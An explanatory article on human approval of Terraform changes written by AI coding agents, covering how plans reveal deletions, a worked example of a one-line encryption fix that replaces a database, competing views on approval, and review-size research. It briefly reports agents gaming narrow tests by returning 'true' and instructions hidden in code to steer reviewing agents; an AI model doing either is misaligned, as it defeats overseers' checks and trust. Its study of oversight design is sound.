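# Human approval of infrastructure changes written by AI agents

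## How an infrastructure change reaches a person for approval

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out servers, networks and databases, which customers can create, change or delete within minutes. Many organisations no longer do this by hand. They describe the resources they want in text files, keep those files under version control as programmers do with source code, and use a tool to create the resources from the files. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and HashiCorp's Terraform is one of the main tools for it.

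AI coding agents now write part of these files. An agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs commands and reads the results until it has finished an assigned task. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examines 349,975 proposed infrastructure changes opened on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026, of which 291,804 involved Terraform. After the researchers set aside changes that came openly from agents or older automation bots, they found traces of an agent in 12.3% of the rest, a share that grew over the period. The sample includes only changes whose title or description named an infrastructure tool, and private company code, where much production infrastructure presumably sits, may look different.

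An organisation usually asks a person to approve an AI agent's infrastructure change before it takes effect. Whether that approval still stops bad changes depends first on what the person sees on the screen when asked.

### From a text file to a running database

A Terraform file consists of blocks, and each block describes one resource. A shortened block for a database looks like this:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
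  engine              = "postgres"
  instance_class      = "db.m7i.large"
  allocated_storage   = 200
  skip_final_snapshot = true
}
```

The block lists only the properties that the database should have, and Terraform works out the steps. To do this, it needs a record of what already exists, called the state. The state links each block to the real resource that Terraform manages and stores that resource's last known settings. On a first run the state is empty, so Terraform plans to create everything in the files, as in HashiCorp's beginner tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*. On later runs it plans only the differences.

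A person or an agent edits the files on a separate branch and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main one. The pull request shows the diff (the lines added and removed) and a description of the change. Automated checks run against it. Scalr's *How to Review AI-Generated Terraform Code*, a guide from a company that sells a platform for running Terraform, recommends checking agent-written changes in this order: a formatter, Terraform's own validation command, a linter, a security scanner, the organisation's policies written as code, and a preview of the change's effects. Validation catches settings that do not exist in the installed provider (the plugin through which Terraform controls AWS or another cloud), a common fault in model-written files, but it cannot catch a bad value in a setting that does exist.

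A repository's owners can require that some of these checks pass, and that a reviewer approve the change, before it can be merged. The checks that must pass are called required checks, and the full set of conditions is called the merge gate.

Merging alters only files. The infrastructure itself changes during the apply, when Terraform carries out a plan, which is the preview it computed beforehand. In the route HashiCorp describes for agents that use its hosted service, HCP Terraform, the agent commits to a feature branch, a person approves the merge, and the merge starts a run that goes through a plan, a cost estimate and a policy check before any apply. HashiCorp sells the service and describes how the route should work, but it gives no figures on how many teams follow it in full.

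### How to read a plan

According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan by reading the real resources to update its state, comparing the configuration files with that state, and proposing actions that would make the real resources match the files. The output lists each resource that has a pending action, with a symbol in front showing the action.

| Mark | Action | What happens to the existing resource |
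|---|---|---|
| `+` | create | there is none yet |
| `~` | update in place | it stays, with some settings changed |
| `-` | destroy | Terraform deletes it |
| `-/+` | replace | Terraform deletes it and then creates a new one |

Some settings can't be changed after a resource is created, so Terraform has to replace the resource when the files specify a different value. The provider's code determines which settings these are. Inside the resource's entry, Terraform writes "forces replacement" next to the setting responsible. Within entries, a tilde also marks every value that changes.

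A Terraform plan ends with a count, such as "Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy." Terraform counts a replaced resource as one addition and one destruction, and "to change" covers only in-place updates. The same line could therefore describe replacing a production database, or adding a server and deleting an unrelated disk. In HashiCorp's tutorial, it ends a plan that destroys only a randomly generated pet name. An approver who reads only the count learns that something will be destroyed, but has to scroll up to find out what.

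Some values appear as "(known after apply)" because they do not exist until the cloud provider has created the resource. An approver cannot check these values, such as the resource's identifier, in advance. When the identifier of an existing resource changes to "(known after apply)", Terraform will usually replace that resource with a new one. Terraform leaves unchanged settings out of the printed plan and masks values that the files mark as sensitive.

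The same plan is available as JSON for programs to read. Each resource in it has a list of actions, such as `["create"]` for a new resource or `["delete","create"]` for a replacement. In the tutorial, the replaced resource also has a reason, `replace_because_cannot_update`. A short script can search these lists for "delete" without interpreting symbols or prose. The file contains passwords in clear text, even those that the printed plan masks, so HashiCorp warns against committing it to version control. Terraform can also now invoke external systems without changing any resource, as Scalr points out, so a script that counts only resource changes will miss those calls.

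### A one-line change that replaces a database

The following case is an illustration. Nobody reported it as an incident, though each step rests on documented behaviour.

The `orders` database above runs on Amazon RDS, the managed database service of AWS. Whoever created it left out encryption at rest, which scrambles the data on disk so that a thief with access to the storage cannot read it. A security scan now fails, and an engineer asks an agent to fix the finding. The agent adds one line:

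```
  allocated_storage   = 200
  skip_final_snapshot = true
+ storage_encrypted   = true
```

The scan passes because scanners of this type check the text of the files, and the edit satisfies their rules. Aqua Security publishes one such rule, with an empty database block as the failing example and a block with `storage_encrypted = true` as the passing one. The rule has a default severity of high, and Datadog, a monitoring company, gives its own version the same rating, so an engineer who sees the finding has good reason to want it gone.

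The plan for this change would read roughly as follows:

```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ id                = "db-4F7K..." -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform would delete the orders database and create an empty one in its place. This is because a customer can encrypt an RDS database only when creating it, according to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*. AWS also lists "Replacement" as the requirement for changing this setting in the reference for CloudFormation, its counterpart to Terraform. In a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user had added the same line to a PostgreSQL database and found that the plan would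 destroy the database. A reply linked to the AWS provider's source code, where the setting carries the flag `ForceNew`, which tells Terraform to destroy and recreate the resource when the value changes.

Whether the data survives depends on settings that the diff does not touch. Pulumi's *aws.rds.Instance* (2025), a reference page for a competing infrastructure-as-code tool, lists the defaults for this kind of database. Deletion protection and automated backups are both off, and if a customer has turned backups on, the default is for AWS to remove them as soon as the database is deleted. The only default that protects the data is a final snapshot, a full copy that AWS takes before deletion, but `skip_final_snapshot = true` turns it off. That line appears in both the basic example on Pulumi's page and the forum user's configuration. An agent or person who starts from the standard example therefore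 gets a database that leaves no copy when it is deleted, unless someone has made one by hand.

AWS offers ways to encrypt an existing database and keep its contents. The customer can take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it and restore a new database from the copy. Or the customer can use a blue/green deployment, which sets up an encrypted second environment alongside the old one and then switches over. Both methods take several steps, which a scanner's one-line example doesn't show.

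The forum user lost nothing, because the database's block also contained `prevent_destroy`, a setting that makes Terraform stop with an error if a plan would destroy the resource. The error message listed disabling the setting and narrowing the plan's scope as ways to continue. The setting therefore protects the database only as long as whoever edits the file next leaves it in.

### Why a plan can contain deletions that the diff does not show

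A reviewer who knew this quirk of RDS could infer the deletion from the added line. In other cases the reviewer can infer less from the diff, because a plan also depends on the state and the real resources, and a diff shows only changes to the files.

A second forum thread, *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, describes a case of this sort. A team made a minor change unrelated to its database, but the new plan included replacing the database. The only difference the user could find was encryption. The files had specified an encrypted database from the start, but the team had created it from an unencrypted snapshot, and a restored database inherits its encryption setting from the snapshot. If the user's suspicion was right, the database had never matched the files, and the next plan anyone ran would have replaced it to correct the mismatch. The thread ends without a confirmed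 diagnosis. The user was worried because the team planned to set up its production database the following Monday.

Renaming has a similar effect. Terraform identifies a resource by its address, which is the type and name at the top of its block. If an agent renames `orders` to `orders_db` while tidying the files, the state still lists a database at the old address but no block describes it, so Terraform plans to delete that database and create a new one. A `moved` block, which maps the old address to the new one, prevents this. Scalr lists renames without `moved` blocks among the riskiest patterns in agent-written Terraform because the diff looks harmless.

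A planned change can also have a cause outside the repository. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user replaces a password written directly in the files with a reference to a variable, then gives the variable a new value in a separate settings file that HashiCorp tells users never to commit. A reviewer reading the diff would see a sensible clean-up, but the plan destroys and replaces a resource. The diff shows neither the new value, which is in the uncommitted file, nor the resource's block, which is in a module (a package of ready-made Terraform code that the project downloads). Terraform can also plan changes with no diff at all. In destroy mode, it plans to delete everything it manages, whatever the files contain.

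This makes deletions hard to study from pull requests alone. Barrak and colleagues label a change destructive if it destroys a stateful resource (one that holds data) or forces its replacement. The two language models that assigned the labels were given the title, description, diff and names of other changed files, but no plan. Among the 240 pull requests the researchers coded by hand to test the labels, three were destructive, and they treat that label as tentative. This method might catch an agent's rename, but it would miss the database from the unencrypted snapshot.

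### Three moments at which someone may have to decide

A person can enter this process while the agent is working, when its pull request is waiting to be merged, or between the plan and the apply. Teams use one or more of these points, and the orders database looks different to the person at each.

A coding agent that runs on a developer's machine commonly asks the user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. The prompt shows the edit or the command, often with a line of explanation from the model. For the orders database, the prompt for the edit shows the added line. A later prompt might show `terraform plan`, which changes no resources, or `terraform apply`, which can. The two commands differ by one word, and whether the user has also seen a plan depends on what the agent ran earlier and how much of the output the tool displays.

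Terraform has its own approval prompt. According to HashiCorp's *Command*, the reference page for the apply step, `terraform apply` without a saved plan computes a fresh plan and prompts for approval unless the `-auto-approve` option is set. Terraform accepts "yes" from whoever controls the terminal, including an agent, so this prompt works as a check only on human operators. When an agent runs the command, the agent's permission prompt may be the only one a person gets to answer.

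At the pull request, the reviewer sees the diff, the checks, and a description, which for an agent's change is often a model's own summary. In the example, these are one added line, a scan that has gone from failing to passing, and perhaps a sentence about improved security. All of this is accurate, but the reviewer won't see that the change causes a deletion unless the team also runs a plan for every pull request and attaches the output. Terraform calls this kind of preview a speculative plan, meaning one that nobody intends to apply as it stands. It can go out of date if someone else changes the same infrastructure between the review and the apply, so HashiCorp advises users to always check the final plan again.

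A Terraform file can contain a data source that runs a local program during planning, so producing a plan for a pull request can execute code that no person has yet approved. Scalr asks reviewers to look at changed module sources and version locks first, and to stop if any of those changes are unexplained.

Between plan and apply, the approver sees the plan itself. For the orders database, that is the entry above, marked `-/+` and "forces replacement". This is the only one of the three points where the approver is certain to be shown the deletion, though in a long plan it may be one entry among hundreds.

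How closely the approval is tied to that plan depends on the set-up. A team can save the plan to a file, and Terraform will then make exactly the listed changes, even if a different machine applies them hours later. Scalr recommends that approval apply to a saved plan or a specific run, because a branch can change after someone has approved it. But Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, so the system that issues the command has to get any approval beforehand. In HCP Terraform, according to HashiCorp, new commits on the chosen branch start a run automatically, and the run then waits for a user's confirmation unless the team has set it to apply on its own. With that automatic setting on, the last human decision is the reviewer's approval of the merge, which is recorded under their name even if they never saw a plan.

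Which of these questions can matter depends on the agent's credentials. Scalr recommends that an agent be able to plan but not apply, and HashiCorp likewise holds that an agent should not approve its own change or push to production outside the governed run. Under that arrangement, a careless answer to a permission prompt does little harm, because the agent can at most propose replacing the orders database. If the agent works with an engineer's full credentials, the same careless answer can let it delete the database.

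## Three views of what human approval is worth

The people who build and run cloud infrastructure disagree about what human approval adds. Some hold that a person should approve every change to production, the systems that customers depend on. Others think that people now approve routine changes with little scrutiny and that automated review would work better. A middle group would require human approval only for the few changes that can do lasting harm and let automated checks approve the rest.

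Suppose an agent proposes both the encryption fix that replaces the `orders` database and a new cost-tracking label for a server. Those who want every change approved would have a person review both. Those who favour automated review would have another program, usually a second agent, examine both and call a person only for a risk or doubt it could not settle. The middle group would let the label through without human review and hold the database change until someone had examined it closely. Under all three views, a person might end up reading the database plan. The groups disagree about how to handle the label, and about whether someone who has spent the day approving labels will still read the database plan before approving it.

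Few organisations hold one position throughout. Amazon and HashiCorp both ask for approval in some places and arrange to do without it in others.

### A person should approve every production change

After an outage in December 2025 that affected one AWS service in one region, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. It blamed misconfigured permissions, disputed a *Financial Times* report that had blamed AI, and said the same mistake could happen with any developer tool or by hand. On this account, the case for peer review has little to do with AI, since anyone can have wider permissions than they realise and a colleague may notice. Amazon does not state this reasoning.

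Amazon's rule is also narrower than it sounds, because a review of who may access production need not cover each change they make there. Reports on a separate run of retail outages claimed that the company had added approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, but Amazon called that false. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's two statements to February 20 and March 11.

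Simon Lynch, a solutions specialist at HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, said in August 2026, "The agent can propose. It should not decide." Lynch accepts that an agent improves its work by testing and retrying, but it can also reason its way to a wrong change that passes every check it ran. HashiCorp therefore wants a gate that the agent cannot alter, made up of written policies, external checks and human approval. It does not want engineers to "babysit every run", and it treats approval as one of several protections, along with narrow credentials and separate projects that limit how far a mistake can spread.

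Much of what an approver needs to know is not in the files. Ryan Fee's review guide for Scalr starts with the workspace, cloud account and region a change targets, because an agent can write a flawless change for the wrong environment. He also warns that an agent may make up a value it cannot find, such as a range of network addresses or a data retention period, and that "a guessed value looks identical to a chosen one." In his experience, an agent's code reads equally well whether it is right or wrong, whereas a person's weak code often looks weak. An engineer on the team may also know things that nobody has to record in a Terraform file, such as that the `orders` database holds the only copy of last year's sales, or that customers have been using the account named "test" since the spring.

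This argument supports approval by someone who has that knowledge. A colleague from another team who clicks "approve" to clear a queue may know no more than the agent.

Some infrastructure changes also cause losses that nobody can undo. A team can roll back a faulty web page within minutes, but if it deletes a database without a snapshot, restoring the Terraform block will not bring back the data. Scalr therefore has reviewers read every deletion and replacement before anything else in the plan, justify each one, and stop if the author's description left a replacement out. *Infrastructure as Code With AI Coding Agents* (Fee, 2026) argues that agents change how people do Terraform work but leave the plan and apply steps as they were, so "the reviewed plan remains the safety boundary."

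Holders of this position also want someone who can answer for the outcome. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says that when the company introduced the pull request in 2008, the merge button did not work until at least one other developer had approved. GitHub credits that choice with building accountability into modern software. HashiCorp argues that without a history of runs and approvals, nobody can work out after a failure what changed, why it passed and who let it through. Scalr wants separate identities for the agent that wrote the change, the automation that checked it and the person who approves the apply. It argues that "conventions don't survive deadline pressure," so it wants the platform to enforce the separation.

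StrongDM, a software company, has instead forbidden human review of its code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation is not ready for it. If a change made under such a rule lost a customer's data, the customer could find no person who had written or reviewed it.

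The vendors have money at stake. HashiCorp and Scalr sell the platforms that hold these changes for approval, and Scalr charges by the run, so it earns more when agents open more changes. GitHub profits both from the platform where people approve merges and from Copilot, its AI assistant that reviews code. These interests don't make the vendors' reasons wrong, but they do mean the vendors benefit when every change passes through a platform, whether or not the approver reads it carefully. Neither HashiCorp nor Scalr offers figures on how often an approver stops a bad plan. Scalr does concede that agents multiply the number of changes while reviewers' attention stays the same.

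### Automated review should replace routine approval

Critics of universal approval accept most of these dangers but deny that a person's approval guards against them. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, makes this case most systematically in *The End of Code Review* (2026). He argues from published work and reports no new experiment. He writes about software in general, and none of his examples is an infrastructure change.

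He takes four goals of code review from earlier research at Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge through the team, and keeping everyone aware of how the code is changing. He then argues that agents can serve all four at lower cost.

He holds that human reviewers catch surface problems but miss deep errors of logic. An agent can review every change, at any hour, using the whole file, the tests and the history of each function, and it can fix what it finds and rerun the tests. Programs already enforce much of style. Agents can also write explanations and documentation at the moment of merging, which he thinks is more dependable than a busy colleague's passing remarks. He makes no separate argument about team awareness, but admits that teams without human review may lose the informal conversations in which people pick up unwritten knowledge, and that they would need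 pair programming or mentoring to replace them. Scalr expects its approver to bring this kind of knowledge.

Most organisations have responded to coding agents by letting the agent write the code and having a person review it. Monperrus calls this a dead end on two independent grounds, and this is the part of the argument most relevant to infrastructure approvals.

One view is that human approval gives no real assurance, for two reasons. First, an agent can write hundreds of plausible, consistent lines containing an error that only tests or a careful trace of the data would expose. The reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. Second, agents increase the number of changes while reviewers have the same hours as before, so reviews become more hurried as the queue grows.

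The argument from scale is mostly arithmetic, but the claim about rubber-stamping is about how people behave. To support that claim, Monperrus cites a 2015 paper on code review at Microsoft, written years before coding agents existed. The paper can support the general point that reviewers miss deep bugs, but it cannot show how people treat code they know an agent wrote.

Finally, he weighs the drawbacks of human review against its benefits. He argues that review takes as many working hours as ever and causes as much delay and friction between colleagues, while there are fewer and fewer defects that a person would catch and an agent would miss. He concludes that the drawbacks already outweigh the benefits, but he estimates neither for any actual team. He also focuses on how many defects people catch, while an infrastructure team may care more about how severe the worst one is. A reviewer who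 finds nothing for a year and then stops the deletion of the `orders` database may have justified all the time spent on review.

Monperrus proposes replacing the human gate with an agent, separate from the one that wrote the change, that reviews every proposed merge. It would attach test coverage, security scan results, style reports and a record of its reasoning to its sign-off. Platforms such as GitHub would give it a signed identity and the power to block merges. A person would step in when the agent reported uncertainty or a change crossed a set risk threshold. He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability." In his conclusion, he adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

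Those exceptions could cover much infrastructure work. Replacing a production database is high-risk by any definition, and nobody may have told the agent, for example, that it holds the only copy of last year's sales. Monperrus and Scalr would probably agree about the `orders` database but disagree about the label.

He also answers objections, some more convincingly than others. Because a model may approve a change without raising the doubts a person usually would, he would run several independent agents, require them to agree, and train them to say when they do not know. Agents from one model family may share blind spots, so he would give security checks to specialised models. He grants that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in the code to steer the reviewing agent, and that human reviewers do not have this weakness. On accountability, he acknowledges that legal and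 organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker, but he argues that ethical scrutiny belongs earlier, when people set requirements, and later, when they monitor the running system. Monitoring would detect the loss of a database but would not recover the data.

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, gives the company's rules in two lines: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans." He writes that before a model released in October 2024, errors piled up during long agent runs until the product collapsed, and that after it, correct work accumulated instead.

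His team found ordinary tests inadequate because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true". The team now writes scenarios, which are complete user stories, and often keeps them outside the codebase so that the agents can't see them. It measures what share of the results would probably satisfy a user. The team runs the scenarios against its own copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira, so it can try thousands an hour, including failures too dangerous to provoke on the real services.

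To work this way, a Terraform team would need a copy of its own resources as well as of AWS's interfaces. A copy built from the team's Terraform files would hide any mismatch between those files and the real resources, such as the one the forum user suspected in the database restored from a snapshot.

Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a smaller change, in which a client's team now needs only an AI tool's approval to merge code. The developer who wrote it regrets the change because they had used reviews to learn unfamiliar parts of the system.

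Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has removed a different approval, the permission prompt. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14 new sessions of its coding agent on several plans would stop asking the user about each action. Instead, a classifier model sorts actions into safe and risky, and aims to block any that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

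Anthropic's main reason is that the prompts ask developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and it believes many people click through by reflex. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the same reason, using the term "approval fatigue". Some users had also avoided the prompts by switching them off or by writing standing rules that let the agent run any Python program, and therefore nearly anything. For those users the classifier adds a check where there was none, so it can be an improvement without matching a careful reader. Anthropic also says that its classifier caught more dangerous commands than paid participants did in a test.

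Anthropic's further reason is that without interruptions the agent can work for hours and its users finish more. This is also a commercial reason, because Anthropic sells that work.

Anthropic does not extend the argument to the case of the `orders` database. Its announcement ends by saying that for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself." The customers it cites as relying on the classifier include Adobe and Nuro, whose engineers still review finished pull requests. Anthropic has removed human approval from one point in the process on the understanding that a person often reviews the work later, but the actions of an agent that holds an engineer's full credentials may never go through that later review.

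### People should approve only the changes that can do lasting harm

In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of its advice to customers who build agents, AWS warns that routing every agent action through human review "produces rubber-stamp approvals" and that reviewing none leaves the agent without limits. It recommends stopping the agent only for decisions that a person's judgment could change, and giving that person the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences. AWS considers approval a formality when the approver sees only the proposed action. It sells services that route and record such approvals, so it shares the vendors' interest in formal workflows, though not in sending everything through them.

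AWS's baseline has three levels. Actions that only read data need no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and riskier operations, such as deleting data, need stricter approval. Applied to Terraform, this is closer to requiring approval for everything than it first appears, because even adding a label to a server is a low-risk change that would need a reviewer. For routine operations, AWS lets a person approve one narrowly defined kind of action in advance. It rejects blanket grants, which remove people from a whole class of operations. The Python rule that some Claude Code users wrote is a blanket grant.

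Selective approval would have advantages even if reviewers never tired. In *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which covers changes to the agents themselves, AWS warns that heavy approval slows routine work and that people bypass it in emergencies. It therefore recommends only automated checks for its lightest category, which covers small edits to an agent's instructions or logging, but approval from a technical lead and a business owner for a change that gives an agent more autonomy. Engineers who skip approval during an outage lose that check when a rushed deletion is most likely.

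Kief Morris, a cloud specialist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, writes on his site, Infrastructure as Code, that many operations teams "are still a manual step for routine changes", even when they use automation tools. He wants their experts to spend the time on the platforms and safeguards that let developers make such changes safely. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) distinguishes between correcting an agent's disappointing work and changing the specifications, checks and instructions that produced it. He favours the second because it improves every later change. As a team gains confidence, agents could score their recommended improvements to those checks and instructions by risk, cost and benefit, and the team could let improvements with certain scores through automatically.

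Morris answers the complaint that language models are unreliable by arguing that human engineers are unpredictable too, and that teams have always combined them with stricter automated steps. He suspects that frequent, standard work will eventually involve no people, a view close to Monperrus's. But he would have people focus on designing the process, and he says less about which individual changes should still wait for a person.

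Some organisations already use rules to decide which changes need a person's approval. At DoorDash, the delivery company, developers used to wait for the security team to approve even small edits to network rules, and wait again if their branch had gone out of date. HashiCorp's *Terraform Code Reviews* describes how DoorDash wrote its security policies as code and had a program check each pull request against them. If the program finds no violation, the security team no longer has to approve the change. HashiCorp's own product, HCP Terraform, also lets a team write conditions for a plan. It approves plans that meet the conditions, and a person decides when a condition fails. This is compatible with Lynch's rule that an agent should not decide, because the decision depends on conditions that people wrote beforehand.

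Amazon's retail division may belong here too. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of its retail systems. That phrase could mean extra approvals, slower releases or more checks, and Amazon's denial of new approval requirements for AI users doesn't settle which.

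The weak point in all these schemes is that someone has to decide in advance which changes count as risky. A destructive change can look harmless, as with the edit that would replace the `orders` database, which is one line that improves security. AWS insists on fixed rules, because text written by an attacker could persuade a model to rate a dangerous request as harmless. Anthropic relies on a model, with added protection against planted instructions. With either method, a destructive change labeled routine goes through without human review.

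### The facts on which the views part

Scalr's advice to read and justify every deletion assumes that people can read a large plan and find the entry that matters. Monperrus assumes that thorough reading takes more effort than reviewers will give. Data on how much of a large change people read, and how many faults they find as changes grow, would be evidence against one assumption or the other. If reviewers can't read changes effectively beyond a certain size, teams could still keep human approval by making changes smaller.

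Anthropic and AWS both believe that frequent approval dulls attention. If they are right, asking people to approve label changes makes them less careful when reviewing database changes, and requiring approval for every change partly defeats its purpose. If people stay alert, universal approval only takes more time. The effect may differ between a permission prompt that appears a hundred times a day and a Terraform plan that a person approves twice a week.

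HashiCorp and Scalr would both run automated checks before a person reviews a change, so that reviewers can save their effort for judgment. Monperrus supposes that passed checks might instead persuade reviewers that the work is already done. For the `orders` database, the security scan passes because of the same line that destroys the data.

Large plans also lead people to rely on summaries. AWS wants approvers to have the key factors without reading through logs, while Scalr warns that a generated summary can omit the one detail that makes a replacement dangerous. Whether model-written summaries report deletions matters to every view that keeps a person in the approval process, because an approver who reads only the summary can object only to what it mentions.

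The case for an answerable person depends on whether the approver judged the change. A name in HashiCorp's run history is useful if that person saw the plan and could have refused it. If they approved a diff that never showed the deletion, an investigator learns whom to ask but little about who decided. Monperrus's exception for legal accountability has the same problem, since a named person who approves by reflex is liable without having judged the change.

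Reported incidents also provide evidence from outside the laboratory. A deletion that no one had to approve supports the vendors' view, while one that a person approved supports Monperrus's. Public reports underrepresent cases where approval worked, because a company has little reason to announce a disaster that a reviewer prevented.

Selective approval also requires that rules or models can identify harmful changes before anyone applies them. A plan clearly marks a database replacement, but it shows other harmful changes, such as a widened permission or a shortened backup period, as ordinary in-place updates.

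## How much of a large change reviewers can read

Scalr asks approvers to read and justify every deletion in a plan, but Monperrus doubts that reviewers will make that much effort. Researchers have studied this for ordinary source code by timing reviewers and counting the faults they found. Much of that work predates coding agents, so it covers people reviewing code written by other people.

### Limits from ordinary code review

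In one of the best-known studies, 50 developers at Cisco Systems carried out 2,500 reviews on a production codebase over ten months. Jason Cohen, who founded the company that made their review software, described the project to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's and published the results in a 2006 book. The main measure was defect density, the number of defects a reviewer found per 1,000 lines, which fell as changes grew larger. An article in CM Crossroads concludes that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 "the absolute maximum", and it advises reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. An account of the book in Dr. Dobb's gives a lower rate, reporting that engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and that their effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour.

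The data behind these limits are less precise than the round numbers suggest. According to Conley, a blogger who summarised the study, the analysts did not fully trust the defect records in the software's database, so they picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. They counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name counted the same as a prevented outage. Reviewers also spent very different amounts of time on the same code, and the analysts found no factor that clearly explained why. Guides such as Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* still repeat the 400-line figure as a rigid limit.

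Lower defect density in longer changes also doesn't by itself show that reviewers read them less carefully. If a reviewer finds five defects in a 200-line change and five in a 1,000-line change, density falls from 25 to 5 defects per thousand lines. The reviewer may have tired halfway through the longer change, or that change may have contained more boilerplate with little in it to find. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to know how many defects each change contained, which usually means planting them.

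*First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment on whether a file's position in a review affects how often people find its defects. Participants reviewed a five-file change online, without knowing that the researchers had planted unrelated defects in two of the files. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw one faulty file first and the other last, and the rest saw the reverse order. A difference in how often people found defects in the first and last files therefore could not arise from one defect being easier to spot. The researchers also recorded how long each file stayed on the screen.

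*Does Order Matter?* (2026), a later study of the same subject, cites earlier research which found that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change, and that pull requests with more lines or files tend to be reviewed less effectively. It treats the effect of file position on attention as established, but the effect of file position on the quality of the finished software as little studied. The finding about size is a correlation, and large changes may simply be harder to review.

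Reviewers' working memory may matter as well as their time. *First Come First Served* also summarises an experiment in which reviewers with more working memory tended to find more delocalised defects, which a reader notices only by combining code from separate places. These defects are common in Terraform. For example, `main.tf` may take a default value from `variables.tf` and pass it to a module containing the database that the value affects, with none of the three looking wrong alone.

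*Does Order Matter?* cites research in which 75% of the defects that reviewers caught were ones that running the program does not expose, mainly maintainability problems. A team that keeps every change under 200 lines might therefore get tidier code but learn little about whether its reviewers would notice a change that deletes the `orders` database.

### How large agents' infrastructure changes are

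Barrak and colleagues measured the size of infrastructure changes on GitHub and tried to work out who or what had written each one. They searched for mentions of five tools (Terraform, CloudFormation, Ansible, Puppet and Chef). GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they split the 17-month period into short windows. They ran every query twice, removed duplicates and kept only pull requests that changed at least one file belonging to those tools. After dropping 819 whose commits were no longer reachable, they had 349,156 pull requests from 49,241 repositories.

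They classified authorship in three steps. First, they attributed a pull request to a disclosed agent if an agent's account had opened it or its metadata carried an agent's signature. Next, they searched every commit in the remaining pull requests for traces such as a co-author line naming an agent or a "Generated with Claude Code" footer. If they found even one, they attributed the pull request to a silent agent, no matter who had opened it. Last, they used GitHub's label for automated accounts to identify older bots, which mostly update dependencies, and counted everything else as human.

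"Human" here means only that the researchers found no trace of an agent. An agent-written change ends up in the human group if the developer removes the footer or the tool never adds one. This probably makes the human and agent groups look more alike than they are.

| Group | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Median files changed | Merge rate | Difference from human merge rate within the same repository |
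|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 71 | 4 | 78.9% | |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 302 | 8 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 247 | 7 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Automation bot | 111,192 | 26 | 1 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

The median silent-agent change is about four times as long as the median human one. Its length falls between the 200 lines that the CM Crossroads article recommends and the article's maximum of 400. It also includes eight files, more than the five in the file-order experiment.

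Medians don't show how much the groups overlap, though. Barrak and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of 0.31 for silent agents. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen agent change is longer than a randomly chosen human one, minus the chance that it is shorter. Ignoring ties, the agent's change would be longer in about 65 of every 100 such pairs, so many people also open very large pull requests.

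Agents usually split their work into two commits, as people do, but they put more code into each, so a reviewer can't count on reading a large change as a series of small steps. Agents also edit the standard files of a Terraform module more often than people do. Silent agents edit `main.tf` in 43% of their pull requests and `variables.tf` in 34%, against 37% and 28% for people. A reviewer has to consider files like these together to find a delocalised defect.

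The number of infrastructure pull requests opened by developers, agents and bots also grew, from about 12,700 in January 2025 to 35,400 in May 2026. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and for 8,057 in May 2026, so about two thirds of the growth came from pull requests without a detected agent. Some of those may contain undetected agent work, but a team that blames agents for its whole review queue may be wrong.

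### Reading time for one week of changes

At 300 lines an hour, the pace at which Cisco's engineers did best, a reviewer needs about 14 minutes for a 71-line change and an hour for a 302-line one. At 500 lines an hour, the fastest pace that CM Crossroads allows, the times are about 9 and 36 minutes. Suppose a team opens 20 infrastructure changes a week and one person reads them all:

| | 20 changes of 71 lines | 20 changes of 302 lines |
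|---|---|---|
| At 300 lines an hour | 4 hours 44 minutes | 20 hours 8 minutes |
| At 500 lines an hour | 2 hours 50 minutes | 12 hours 5 minutes |

The reviewer spends about an hour a day in the first column, but half the working week in the second at the slower pace. Reviewing a single 302-line change also takes an hour, and reviewers get much worse after that, according to the Dr. Dobb's account.

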